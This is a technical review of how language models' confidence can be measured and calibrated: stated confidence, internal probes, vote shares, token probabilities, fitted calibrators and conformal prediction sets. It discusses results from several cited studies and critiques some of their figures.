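Several studies suggest that a model's internal calculations contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right, then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values, to predict this success rate. In one Qwen model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

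A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal values. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the Qwen model, the cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's internal values contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but that the model doesn't use this estimate when it states a confidence.

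The angle alone is weak evidence for that. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are also nearly at right angles, and two probes can give correlated outputs even if their weights aren't aligned. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Adding a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to Mistral 7B's internal values changed its average stated confidence on maths questions from 65% to anywhere between 23% and 99%. In this test, the model only rated its confidence and didn't solve the problems. Its stated confidence could therefore change by 76 points with no change in its mathematical knowledge.

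Miao and Ungar also read the accuracy estimate and then steered the stated confidence towards it. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method requires changing the model's internal values while it runs, which users of most commercial models cannot do.

Miao and Ungar also found that the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, with a cosine as low as −0.63. This suggests asking for confidence separately, but tests of the stated numbers don't all agree. With GPT-3.5, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues got a lower ECE when the model gave one guess and its confidence together than when they asked for the confidence afterwards (0.068 against 0.131 on trivia). Polat and colleagues found a similar pattern in chemistry. Neither study exactly tests the recommendation of Miao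 and Ungar, whose separate prompt asked for a confidence without any answer.

### Training models to state their confidence

If the information is there, training might teach a model to report it. A natural reward for this combines correctness with the Brier score. Let *z* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *c* be the stated confidence:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

As with the Brier score, the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 0.6 and about 0.24 when it states 0.95.

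In practice, the model may rarely produce the better number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to maths problems from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the values were high even when the answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's own responses earn a high reward. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of its answers, it will rarely be rewarded for stating 0.6. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that, in this case, training's total push on the scores from which the model chooses its confidence is at most 2% of the largest difference in reward between two values.

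The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, but the model also learns to distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same question. CalibSFT then selects the examples so that every target value is equally common. For wrong answers, it trains the model only on the confidence part, so that the model doesn't learn to copy bad reasoning.

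The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others. All the training used mathematics.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
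| The same, after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On mathematics, this is a large improvement in both calibration and discrimination. Outside mathematics, the fully trained model's Brier score was 0.232, only a little better than the 0.248 it would have scored by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. Training a model to state its confidence on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee that its confidence will be useful on another.

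Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, to estimate in one reply how often ten sampled answers would be correct. He registered the plan before collecting any evaluation data. The original model stated nearly maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions, counted the correct ones, and converted each count to a target confidence between 5% and 95%.

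The registered plan failed. It limited training to the 1,107 questions whose most frequent answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. Nearly all of those questions had a target confidence of 95%, so the training data contained hardly any examples of low confidence. The model's AUROC fell to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which the plan had not included. The model became better at flagging its errors, with AUROC rising to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now stated only 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time at 95% and 22.3% of the time at 5%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. The model also still made more errors than it had before training.

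The targets were based on how many samples matched the answer key, not on vote shares as the title suggests. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its vote share is 1 but its target is 5%. The paper's AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples also comes from counting matches with the answer key, which a system in use doesn't have. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to roughly predict its success rate, but not how well a vote share, or a stated estimate of one, would have done on these questions.

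### Both kinds of score on the same questions

Few studies measure stated confidence, vote shares and token probabilities together. The small comparisons in the two previous sections were largely inconclusive. Neither PROBE's composite nor its stated confidence ranked diagnoses better than chance, and Ding's 50 questions were too few to distinguish how well three scores performed.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They asked 14 models to pick the correct answer from each of 350 pairs in which the wrong answer had only a subtle error. They used one prompt to get a choice and a stated confidence. They ran a second prompt, which requested only a choice, ten times per pair and used the majority's share as the confidence.

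| Model | Accuracy: stated prompt | Accuracy: vote | ECE: stated | ECE: vote share | Brier: stated | Brier: vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 71.7% | 0.310 | 0.151 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 76.0% | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
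| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE for nine of the 14 models, but on the Brier score each method was better for seven. Six of the seven models that did better with vote shares can reason at length before answering: o3-mini, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and two models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The seventh is Mistral-Nemo, whose result is hard to interpret because its accuracy was only about 20% on a two-way choice. GPT-4o, the three GPT-4.1 models and most of the others that did better with stated confidence normally answer straight away.

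A likely explanation is that a reasoning model attempts the problem separately for each of its ten samples, while a model that answers immediately draws all ten votes from the same few token probabilities, which are often close to 0 or 1. GPT-4.1's figures imply an average vote share of about 0.98 if nearly all its calibration error is overconfidence. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.345, compared with 0.349 for the vote share, so reading the probabilities from one call would have been about as informative as making ten calls. The samples are too small and the models too varied to prove this explanation, and the two prompts differed in more than whether they asked for a confidence.

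Hobelsberger and colleagues' test of Llama 3.2 3B, introduced earlier for its mathematics results, also covers yes-or-no questions, reading comprehension and trivia. It doesn't include a plain vote share. One of its scores is the average similarity in meaning between five answers. Another is a vote share in which each answer counts in proportion to its own stated confidence. If three answers agree at 90% and two others are at 100%, that score is 270/470, or 0.57, instead of 0.60. The table gives the AUROC of each score:

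| Questions | Stated once | Confidence-weighted vote | Similarity of five answers | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.646 | 0.636 | – | 0.673 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.836 |
| Trivia | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 | 0.841 |
| School mathematics | 0.548 | 0.736 | – | 0.838 |

On the mathematics problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. Because the stated values were so close to 100%, the vote weighted by them was nearly a plain vote share, and it ranked the answers much better than stated confidence did. Token probabilities ranked the answers best on all four sets of questions. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to between 0 and 1 using the range of values in the test set, so an answer's score depended partly on the other questions. A live system would need a fixed scale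 from earlier data.

The calibration figures are less reliable. The weighted vote on mathematics has an average confidence of 47% and an accuracy of 78%, so its ECE must be at least 0.31, but the paper's table gives 0.145. On trivia, where the figures are consistent, the ECE was 0.134 for the similarity score, 0.147 for the token probabilities and 0.309 for the single stated number.

### How the scores respond to evidence

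These comparisons mostly test what the model already knows. When the model also reads documents, a good score should change as the documents change. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with different versions of a supporting text. The table shows the average stated confidence and the accuracy:

| Text supplied | GPT-3.5: confidence | Accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | Accuracy |
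|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 67% | 0.93 | 73% |
| Supporting text | 0.94 | 84% | 0.99 | 92% |
| About half of it | 0.93 | 77% | 0.95 | 82% |
| All of it, plus half as many contradicting sentences | 0.95 | 85% | 0.98 | 91% |
| Contradicting sentences only | 0.83 | 57% | 0.88 | 68% |
| Text about another question | 0.71 | 53% | 0.86 | 70% |

When the supporting text was present, adding contradicting sentences barely changed the model's stated confidence, even when there were as many contradicting as supporting sentences. A vote share over the sentences would have dropped from 1 to 0.67 with half as many contradicting as supporting sentences, and to 0.5 with equal numbers. The model was right to disregard the contradictions here, because they were false and its accuracy didn't fall. But if sources really disagreed, the same behaviour would hide the disagreement from the user, while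 a vote share would show it.

Stated confidence fell when the contradictions appeared alone, but for GPT-3.5 it fell much less than accuracy did. Across the tests, only the fall in GPT-4o's stated confidence was statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues also varied how reliable the text seemed while keeping the correct answer in it, for instance by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous online post. Stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers both rose when the text seemed more reliable, but token probabilities didn't consistently rise. Accuracy didn't always rise either. In the test of stated confidence, both models were more accurate with the less credible source, so the higher confidence made calibration worse. An unweighted tally ignores differences in apparent reliability, so it avoids this error but loses useful information when those differences matter.

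Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) found in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that elicited probabilities can also reflect how much evidence a model has rather than how useful that evidence is. They gave models questions that needed three paragraphs, each supplying one step, and measured confidence as the token probability of choosing to answer rather than seek more information. On questions where each step depended on the one before, Qwen3.5-9B had a confidence of 0.71 with the first two paragraphs but answered correctly only 6% of the time. After the model was trained on its measured success rates with different sets of paragraphs, its confidence with the first two fell to 0.16. Counting paragraphs wouldn't have helped either, because each one supplied a step in the same argument rather than a separate vote for an answer.

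A medical case in the same paper shows the problem. A newborn has a bowel obstruction whose cause only a biopsy can confirm. Given only the medical history, the model named the disease in two of ten attempts, yet its untrained confidence was 0.96. Given the history, the X-ray and the biopsy, it was right in all ten attempts, but its confidence rose by only 0.04, to 1.00.

In this study, the better form of elicited probability depended on the model. For Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, the stated number was closer to the success rate than the token probability was on all three datasets, with squared errors of 0.131 and 0.219 respectively on hospital cases. For Qwen3.5-4B, the token probability was closer on all three, with a squared error of 0.143 on hospital cases, against 0.190 for the stated number.

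### Differences in kind

A user can see the same score of 0.83 when five of six documents agree, when the model gives an answer five times in six, or when the model writes "83%". Tallies of documents and vote shares over repeated answers both measure agreement, and an answer's token probability is close to a vote share for one wording. Only stated confidence and P(True) come from asking the model about correctness, which gives them an advantage on questions that the model can't answer. A model might name the same colour for the Madrid kiosk in all ten samples, for a vote share of 1, and still state a confidence of 25%. The better models in ConfidenceBench did state about 25% on such questions. Stated confidence and P(True) are also easier to apply to essays and programs, because they don't require grouping equivalent answers.

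An elicited probability can draw on background knowledge as well as the listed items. A model that reads the six documents about the auditor may also have learned in training that companies seldom change auditors, or may detect that five of the articles reword one press release. A tally leaves out both facts. But nobody can tell how much of a stated 90% comes from the documents and how much from training data, which may be out of date. A tally is safer for questions about recent events and for users who want to know what the documents support.

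The scores also differ in how many values they can take. A vote share from ten calls can only be a multiple of 0.1. Stated confidence could take any of 101 whole-number values from 0 to 100, but models tend to use only a few of them, and no threshold can separate outputs that share a value. Token probabilities are much finer-grained, which helps when a program has to rank many short answers and send the least certain to a human.

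A model's stated confidence can change when the program repeats the request, unlike a tally of fixed verdicts. In ConfidenceBench, which ran each model three times at a temperature of 1, the standard deviation of a model's Brier score between runs ranged from 0.001 to 0.021. Each score is an average over 200 questions, and the confidence for a single question can vary more. Averaging the numbers from repeated requests would reduce this variation, but it would remove the main practical advantage of stated confidence, which is that it takes one call where a vote takes ten.

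Stated confidence depends heavily on how the request is worded. On the same science questions, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.340 when Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked for the confidence number after one answer, 0.234 when they asked for both together, and 0.065 when they asked for four guesses. If a developer finds that stated confidence works badly, the prompt may therefore be the cause. The prompt also affects vote shares, because it changes how the model reads a document or answers a question, but the counting rule has no wording to vary.

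A tally is the better choice when someone has to justify a decision later, because an outsider can check it against the documents, correct a wrong reading and recalculate the score. A probability stated by the model, such as 83%, has no such steps to inspect. The model may add an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the number. Anyone with the same open-weight model and prompt can recompute token probabilities, but can't trace them to particular pieces of evidence. With a commercial model, even repeating the request depends on the company keeping the model available, and Anthropic has since retired the Claude 1 model used in the 2023 tests.

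## How a vote count can be turned into a calibrated probability

The most direct way to turn a tally into a probability is to look up how often the same tally has been right before. Suppose the developers of the auditor system check 300 of its answers, each based on six documents, and leave out ties. They might find this:

| Documents for and against | Vote share | Answers checked | Observed accuracy | Margin of error |
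|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 1.00 | 120 | 0.90 | ±0.05 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.83 | 100 | 0.78 | ±0.08 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.67 | 80 | 0.60 | ±0.11 |

From then on, the system reports 0.78 for a vote of five to one. The table is a calibrator, a function fitted on labelled cases to turn a raw score into a probability. It requires no assumptions about item accuracy or independence, because the observed accuracies are already lower if documents often copy each other or the model often misreads them.

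The drawback is that this method needs many labels. If the number of documents varies from one to ten, there are 30 possible tallies without ties, so checking 100 answers for each takes 3,000 labels. Collecting enough answers with rare tallies would take especially long.

### Fitted curves

A curve needs fewer labels because neighbouring tallies share information. The usual choice is logistic regression, here applied to the margin *m*:

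$$P(\text{correct} \mid m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(am + b)}}$$

With *a* = 0.45 and *b* = −0.5, this gives 0.90, 0.79 and 0.60 for the three tallies in the table. Condorcet's formula with an even prior is the special case in which *b* is zero and *a* is the log-odds of the item accuracy. For independent documents with an accuracy of 0.7, the slope *a* would be 0.85. A fitted slope of 0.45 corresponds to independent documents with an accuracy of only 0.61, so a low slope can be a sign of shared errors.

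Many systems apply the same curve to the log-odds of a score instead of to the margin, a method known as Platt scaling. A vote share of 1 has infinite log-odds, so the program must first replace it with a value such as 0.999.

Isotonic regression fits the data with steps that never go down as the vote gets stronger, and assumes nothing else about the curve's shape. If answers with a five-to-one vote had been right 58 times in 100 and those with a four-to-two vote 48 times in 80, the stronger vote would have the lower accuracy (0.58 against 0.60), so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both 106/180, or 0.59. This flexibility makes it more likely than a two-parameter curve to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

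Both methods assume that a higher score means a more reliable answer, which isn't always true. Among Google's web facts, those with a vote share of 1 were less often true than those with somewhat lower shares, because many of them rested on a single faulty extraction. A table with separate rows for one item and ten items can reproduce that drop, which no rising curve over the share can do.

### Why a rising curve can't improve the ranking

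A strictly rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. (Isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties.)

In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) combined five answers and stated confidences from a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on school maths problems. The combined score was far too low, with an ECE of 0.428. A logistic curve fitted on other problems reduced the ECE to 0.028 and the Brier score from 0.262 to 0.074, but left the AUROC unchanged at 0.862.

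A calibrator of this kind is therefore enough if the scores already rank answers well. If half of the unanimous answers are wrong, it can correctly assign each a probability of 0.5, but it can't distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. Doing so requires information the score leaves out, such as the number of items, their sources or the model's stated confidence.

### Smoothing and unanimous votes

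Another simple repair changes the count itself. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses it in a system that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. A language model says ten times whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. If *n_c* of *N* answers name condition *c*, its estimated probability is

$$p_c = \frac{n_c + v}{N + 4v}$$

Smoothing adds *v* imaginary votes to each of the four options before computing the vote share. A vote of ten out of ten becomes 0.79 if *v* is 1 and 0.97 if *v* is 0.1. Smoothing also distinguishes large tallies from small ones with the same raw share, since one vote out of one becomes only 0.40 if *v* is 1. But it always lowers the leading share, so it makes calibration worse when the raw share is already too low, as it often is with many independent documents.

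Derner chose *v* to maximize the probability of the correct labels for 432 household instructions. The test covered three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. Between 74% and 98% of the votes were unanimous, so the fitted *v* depends mostly on how often unanimous votes were wrong on those instructions. It ranged from 0.063, which gives a unanimous vote a probability of 0.98, to 0.562, which gives it 0.86.

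That difference determines what the robot does. Carrying out a clear instruction has a loss of 0, while carrying out an ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe one has a loss of 5, 3 or 20, respectively. Asking a question has a loss of 1, 0, 1 or 2 in the same four conditions. After ten votes for "clear", the expected loss is proportional to 28*v* for acting and 10 + 4*v* for asking. The robot therefore acts only if *v* is below 5/12, which corresponds to a probability above 0.893 that the instruction is clear.

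Without reasoning, Haiku and Gemma had fitted values just above this limit, so their robots never carried out a clear instruction. This caution was defensible on household instructions, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes in the test were wrong. But in two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were right and every question was unnecessary. The average penalty per instruction was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for asking the model what to do. If *v* had been 0.398 instead of 0.447, the penalty would have been 0.039.

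Derner's remedy is to have the model also rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1, and to combine these ratings with the vote in a logistic regression. The same 432 labels are enough to fit the regression. In cross-validation, the Brier score, in a version that adds the errors for all four conditions, fell from 0.189 for the smoothed vote to 0.165. Average cost fell from 0.372 to 0.277 on household instructions and from 0.117 to 0.052 in the new settings.

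The new method needs 11 calls to the model. Derner selected it from 120 variants that he defined after seeing test results, although the selection rule used only the labelled household data. On a third set of instructions, which other researchers wrote for smart homes, asking the model once for the probabilities of the four conditions had the same average cost (0.120) as the new method.

### Weighting votes by confidence

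Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, let answers count for more when the model is more confident in them. Their method, CISC, samples *m* answers and gets a confidence *c_i* for each. The weight of answer *i* is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}$$

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. The setting *T* controls how much confidence matters. Suppose two samples say "1912" with a confidence of 0.6 and one says "1914" with 0.9. If *T* is 1, "1912" wins with 60% of the weight. If *T* is 0.2, "1914" wins with 69%.

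Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned *T* on 10% of their questions and tested nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. Using P(True) as the confidence gave the best results. On average, plain voting needed 18.6 samples to match the accuracy of CISC with ten. When both methods used the same number of samples, CISC's accuracy was only 1.6% higher in relative terms with five samples and 1.1% higher with ten.

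CISC is meant to choose better answers, and the experiments don't test whether the winner's weight is calibrated. There is little reason to expect calibration, since *T* is tuned for accuracy and changing it can give the weight almost any value. A developer who wants a probability should fit a calibrator to the weighted share too.

The results also show that calibration is a poor guide for choosing a confidence score to use as a weight. Asking the model for a 0 or 1 gave the lowest ECE after rescaling, 0.005, but saved the fewest samples. P(True) had an ECE of 0.030 and saved the most. A method that assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one can be perfectly calibrated, yet it gives all answers to the same question equal weight. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, P(True) was higher for the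 correct one 62% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

### Allowing for the possibility that every answer is wrong

A vote share divides all the probability among the answers that the model gave, even if none is right. DirEAG, the method of Xu and colleagues, adds a "none of these" option. It asks the model each question with five prompts that range from cautious to confident, and collects an answer and a stated confidence from each. A logistic curve with its own offset for each prompt corrects the confidence to a value *q_ℓ*. The support for answer *a* is

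$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\eta}{k+1} + \sum_{\ell:\,a_\ell = a} w_\ell\, q_\ell$$

and the support for "none of these" is

$$\alpha(\varnothing) = \frac{\eta}{k+1} + \beta_0 + \gamma \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,(1 - q_\ell)$$

where *k* is the number of different answers, *w_ℓ* is the weight of prompt *ℓ*, and *η*, *β*₀ and *γ* are constants. Dividing each support by the total gives the probabilities. (They are the averages of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one.)

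Suppose three prompts each give the answer 42 with a corrected confidence of 0.8, and two each give 40 with 0.5. If *η*, *γ* and all the weights are 1 and *β*₀ is 0, the supports are 2.73 for 42, 1.33 for 40 and 1.93 for neither. The probability of 42 is then 0.46, compared with a vote share of 0.60.

The fitted model has 14 parameters, and a final logistic curve adds two more. Xu and colleagues also tested a version that ignores the stated confidences and passes little more than a count through the final curve. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on a harder version of that set. The plain vote share comes from five ordinary samples, so it is based on different answers.

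| Model and problems | ECE: plain share | ECE: count and curve | ECE: full DirEAG | Brier: count and curve | Brier: full DirEAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder | 0.213 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| Mistral 7B, harder | 0.173 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
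| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 2 9B, harder | 0.282 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.183 | 0.168 |

On the harder problems, fitting a curve to the vote count alone removes most of the calibration error. Full DirEAG had a lower ECE than this simpler version in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset and a lower Brier score in six, but most of the differences are small. The stated confidences helped most with Gemma on the harder problems, where AUROC rose from 0.784 to 0.827.

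The five special prompts can also make the answers less accurate. With Qwen, ordinary voting got 56% of the harder problems right and DirEAG got 45%, although DirEAG was more accurate with Mistral.

### Using ties as well as votes

When a language model judges which of two texts is better, it may also call a tie, and a majority vote then depends heavily on how readily it does so. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) found in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* that Gemini 2.5 Flash's tie rate on the same translations ranged from 12% to 38%, depending on the prompt's wording.

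Their method uses all three counts. If *A* votes favour the first text, *B* the second, and *C* of the *n* votes are ties, the probabilities satisfy

$$\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = \left(\frac{A+1}{B+1}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) \propto e^{\eta_0}\left(\frac{C+1}{n+1}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where the tie term is relative to the geometric mean of the other two. With *β* = 1, a five-to-four vote gives odds of 1.2 for the first text over the second, and nine to nothing gives odds of 10. A majority vote treats these results alike. The labelled cases determine *β*, *η*₀ and *γ*, so the method learns how much a tie vote means for this judge and task.

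The fitted method typically used 50 to 100 labels, and in the two tasks that Dadkhahi and colleagues show in detail, adding labels beyond about 100 hardly helped. With 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of factual answers, it picked the right one of three verdicts 57% of the time, compared with 42% for the majority vote. A tie was the correct verdict for 53% of those pairs, but the majority vote produced one for only about 6%. On Chinese-to-English translations, the majority vote produced too many ties, 49% of the pairs compared with 18% in the human raters' consensus. The fitted method reduced this to 33% and raised accuracy from 54% to 61%.

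All of these gains are in the choice of verdict. The fitting procedure rewards accurate probabilities, but Dadkhahi and colleagues don't report an ECE or a Brier score.

### Keeping the weak judges

A program may have votes from dozens of different models and be tempted to drop the least accurate. Li argues for keeping them all and calibrating the result. The method gives each judge a log-odds weight based on labelled cases. A judge that was right in *k* of *n* cases gets log((*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* + 1)), which is 0.69 for seven out of ten and 0.83 for 70 out of 100, so the weight is more cautious when there are fewer labels. The weighted vote gives a probability *p*, and a final curve, called beta calibration, corrects it:

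$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \log p + b \log(1-p) + c)}}$$

An extra vote can't worsen the best achievable Brier score, because someone who knows exactly how all the judges behave can always ignore one. But in practice, a program has to estimate how each judge behaves, and every extra judge adds estimation errors.

Before the final calibration, dropping judges improved both accuracy and the Brier score. On 350 pairs of answers, the best three of 38 judges were right 80% of the time with a Brier score of 0.148, while the full panel was right 74% of the time with a score of 0.229. After calibration, the full panel had the lower logarithmic loss in 11 of 12 comparisons across four benchmarks. On one benchmark, the loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five judges.

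These losses are suspiciously low. The same calibration supposedly raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on the 350 pairs from 70.4% to 100%. A rising curve can only move the cutoff between the two verdicts, and one cutoff is very unlikely to separate all the cases when the vote is wrong on about 30% of them. More likely, nearly all the test cases had the same correct label, so the calibrator could succeed by always predicting it. If so, the comparison doesn't show how well either panel would do on ordinary data. The theoretical argument still holds, but the claim that full panels usually win in practice needs a new test.

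### A test on human-rights cases

More elaborate formulas for combining evidence can give worse results. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested several on predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in its judgments. Each case has roughly 20 to 25 paragraphs of facts, and each paragraph served as an evidence item. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored each paragraph from 0 to 1 for how strongly it pointed to a violation, and also estimated the probability of a violation for the whole case.

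On 200 cases, half with violations, the combined scores were no better than the models' own estimates:

| Method | Opus 4.8: AUROC | ECE | GPT-5.5: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate for the whole case | 0.830 | 0.158 | 0.851 | 0.205 |
| Paragraph scores, combined by formula | 0.816 | 0.457 | 0.783 | 0.463 |

A plain average of the paragraph scores had an ECE of 0.160 for Opus and 0.125 for GPT-5.5, so the formulas made calibration worse. One formula, Bayesian updating, started from the 89.8% rate of violations in the training data and treated each paragraph's score as a probability that already included this rate. It therefore counted a score of 0.7 as evidence against a violation, because 0.7 is below 0.898. But the models presumably used any score above 0.5 to indicate evidence for a violation.

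In one case where the court found a violation, Opus scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79, but the formula gave a probability of 0.12. Saka describes the error as a pull towards the more common outcome, but here it was towards the less common one. The correct calculation depends on what the scores mean, which nobody had checked, so the fault isn't in Bayes's theorem. Even with the right starting point, the formula would treat overlapping paragraphs of one case file as independent.

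Dempster–Shafer combination, a method from Shafer's theory of evidence, did worst. In a 1,000-case test that replaced the language models with a simple word-frequency program, its AUROC was 0.541, compared with 0.834 for the plain average. After 20 or more paragraphs, it often gave almost full confidence to the wrong verdict.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Saka also added a conformal step, which returns a set of verdicts instead of a single probability. Here the set is "violation", "no violation" or both. The basic procedure is short:

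1. Take *n* labelled cases that played no part in fitting the score.
2. For each, calculate one minus the probability that the system gave to the true verdict.
3. Sort these errors and choose a cutoff. For 90% coverage with 99 cases, it is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, return every verdict whose error would be at or below the cutoff.

The set then contains the true verdict at least 90% of the time, even if the score is uncalibrated or poor, provided the new case comes from the same population as the 99 labelled ones. In that case, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

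The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any of the labelled cases would not change the probabilities. Random draws from one stable population meet this requirement, but cases from a new court or a later year may not.

The coverage guarantee also doesn't ensure that single verdicts are reliable. A system that returns both verdicts for 80% of cases is never wrong on those cases, so it reaches 90% coverage even if half of its single verdicts on the other 20% are wrong. The sets produced by Dempster–Shafer combination met the coverage target, but about three quarters of its single verdicts were wrong.

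In Saka's tests with a target of 90%, the combined scores reached 91.3% coverage for Opus and 92.1% for GPT-5.5. Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, argues that the real benefit is deciding which cases need a human. With the combined scores without Dempster–Shafer, the system sent about 87% of its would-be errors to a reviewer, compared with 68% when it used the models' own estimates. But it decided far fewer cases by itself, about 21% instead of 51% to 59%. Dividing the errors that got through by the cases it decided gives an error rate of about 20% to 22%, higher than the 12% to 14% for the models' own estimates.

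A tuned version did better. It used the word-frequency program, recalibrated the combined score and set a separate threshold for each verdict. On the full set of 1,000 cases, it decided 14% automatically and was right in 96.8% of those. Always answering "violation" would be right in about 90% of all cases.

Even then, it couldn't guarantee an error rate of at most 5% for the rare "no violation" verdicts, and the error rate exceeded 5% in 46% of random splits of the data. There were too few labels. If a system makes no errors in 25 checked cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 checked cases without an error.

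Conformal sets can also work directly on a vote count. Derner used the unsmoothed vote over ten answers and let the robot act only if the set contained a single condition. In the new settings, the average cost was 0.053, nearly the same as the 0.052 of the much more elaborate method. On household instructions, it was clearly higher (0.399 against 0.277).

### What breaks a calibrator

A calibrator fitted on one set of cases may not suit another, most obviously when the topic changes. Gemma's unanimous votes were right 81% of the time in household tests and every time in the new settings. Derner cites earlier work in which calibrators fitted on one subject made calibration worse on another in about a third of transfers. Transfer can also work in one direction but not the other. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that settings fitted on Chinese-to-English translations worked well for English-to-German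 ones, but transferring settings the other way usually did harm.

Changing the model has a similar effect, even if the change looks minor. When Derner turned on a short reasoning step in Claude Haiku, the best value of *v* fell from 0.562 to 0.063, so the probability for a unanimous vote should have risen from 0.86 to 0.98. The varying number of ties shows that a new prompt can change the votes as much as a new model. Commercial models can also change without notice if a program calls them by a general name instead of a dated version.

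A change in how the program selects evidence is easier to miss, because the model and the topics stay the same. Suppose the search program behind the auditor system starts to return more rewritten press releases, and half of the system's six-to-nothing votes are now each based on copies of a single release. If those votes are right 70% of the time and the other half are still right 90% of the time, the accuracy of a unanimous vote falls to 80%. The lookup table still gives 0.90, and unanimous votes become more common.

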